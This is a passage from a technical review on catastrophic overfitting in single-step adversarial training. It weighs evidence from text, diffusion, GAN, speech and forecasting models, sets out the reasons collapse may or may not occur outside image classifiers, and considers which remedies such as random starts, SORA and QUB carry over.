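| Gemma-2B, one-step CAPO (Xhonneux and colleagues) | Automated search for added text | Not found in text, not tested on embeddings |
| GAN discriminators, FGSM on real images (AS-GAN) | FGSM only | Not tested |
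| Speech recognisers, FGSM and moving-window steps | No attack, or a single-step attack | Not tested |

The diffusion result comes closest to a direct test, because a collapse should make PGD far more damaging than FGSM. But FID was a doubtful measure of the damage, and the tests covered only finished models, so they would have missed a temporary collapse during training. The GAN result covers only one simple dataset.

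The text attacks on BERT and Gemma-2B are evidence that the models kept some practical robustness, but they don't rule out a collapse in the embedding space, because they can reach only the points that correspond to real tokens. The agreement in sign that Yang and colleagues measured doesn't rule it out either, because it came from models without single-step training.

In forecasting, Krishan and colleagues apparently generated the perturbations from the original model, so retraining could not weaken the attack and the usual form of catastrophic overfitting could not develop.

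### Reasons to expect a difference

Small perturbations are the most plausible protection against catastrophic overfitting. In image classifiers, it becomes more likely as ε grows, and many text and GAN methods use perturbations that are small compared with the input. But no value of ε is safe for every dataset. On TissueMNIST at ε = 3/255, a PreActResNet-18 trained with FGSM scored 81.4% against FGSM and 0.3% against PGD.

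**L2 steps** could help because, unlike sign steps, they barely move entries whose gradient is close to zero and may soon change sign. ZeroGrad uses a related idea, skipping the entries with the smallest gradients when it takes a step. It kept a PreActResNet-18 robust on CIFAR-10, but a WideResNet-28-10 still collapsed to 0.0% robust accuracy. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also induced collapse with L2 perturbations, so the norm alone doesn't prevent it. An L2 version of SORA reached 53.7% accuracy against PGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, but without a plain L2 baseline, this result can't show whether SORA was necessary.

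**Short fine-tuning** leaves less time for catastrophic overfitting, which occurred after thousands of updates in the CIFAR-10 runs. This protects a language model tuned for a few hundred updates better than one tuned for 30 epochs, like BERT in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

Starting from pretrained weights could make catastrophic overfitting less likely, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. It could also make it more likely. A randomly initialised network has well-aligned gradients, while ordinary training can make the loss around an input quite nonlinear, so a pretrained model may start closer to the conditions in which a single gradient step fails. None of the studies compares pretrained with random initialisation.

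A **transformer architecture** does not always prevent catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* trained small vision transformers from scratch and suggests they are less prone to collapse than convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, a transformer trained with plain FGSM scored 25.4% against both FGSM and PGD, but its clean accuracy was only 38.0%, so it may have learned too little to collapse. On PathMNIST, the same kind of network scored 82.4% against FGSM and 8.2% against PGD.

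Regression losses don't use class labels, but the FGSM step can still contain information about the true value. If a model forecasts 3 and the true value is 5, the step pushes the forecast down, so the direction of the step indicates that the true value is higher. A regression model can also learn to give the right output at the end of the step and a wrong one halfway along it. In diffusion training, the target moves with the perturbation, so a model can't succeed by ignoring the perturbation. But it could still learn to respond correctly only to perturbations of one length, so random starts and varied values of ε are worth using.

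For these reasons, collapse is less likely in short text fine-tuning with small L2 steps than in long FGSM training of an image classifier, but the reasons are too weak to justify skipping a multi-step test.

### Which remedies carry over

The same monitor can be used for models that have no accuracy to measure if the program instead tracks the gap between the model's losses under one-step and ten-step attacks. A sudden widening of that gap is a warning sign of catastrophic overfitting.

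Random starting noise works unchanged on audio and images, apart from the units of ε. It needs a new scale for embeddings with an L2 limit, because uniform noise between −ε and ε in each of 15,360 entries, the size of a 20-token input in the earlier example, has a typical L2 length of 72ε. The program should instead draw a random direction, leave out padding, and set the length directly. In a diffusion model, the noise prediction target has to shift by both the random start and the gradient step.

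SORA's adaptive step needs only gradients, so it works with any differentiable loss. For an L2 step, the ratio becomes g·g′/‖g‖₂². However, the constant 0.02 and the cap of 2ε are in pixel units, so they need new values for embeddings or audio features. GradAlign is equally general, but the computation it requires would be a serious obstacle for a large language model.

The penalty on abnormal examples can use any loss that can be compared before and after the step. For language models, it would have to apply to either whole texts or single tokens, and for diffusion models, it would have to compare losses with different targets. Applying LIET to language models needs more thought because the later tokens that serve as labels are also part of the input.

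The QUB loss transfers directly to next-token prediction, because each token has its own cross-entropy loss and the same limit on curvature holds for a vocabulary of any size. Squared error is already quadratic in the model's output, so its tightest quadratic bound is the loss itself, and forecasters and diffusion models trained with it would gain nothing from QUB.
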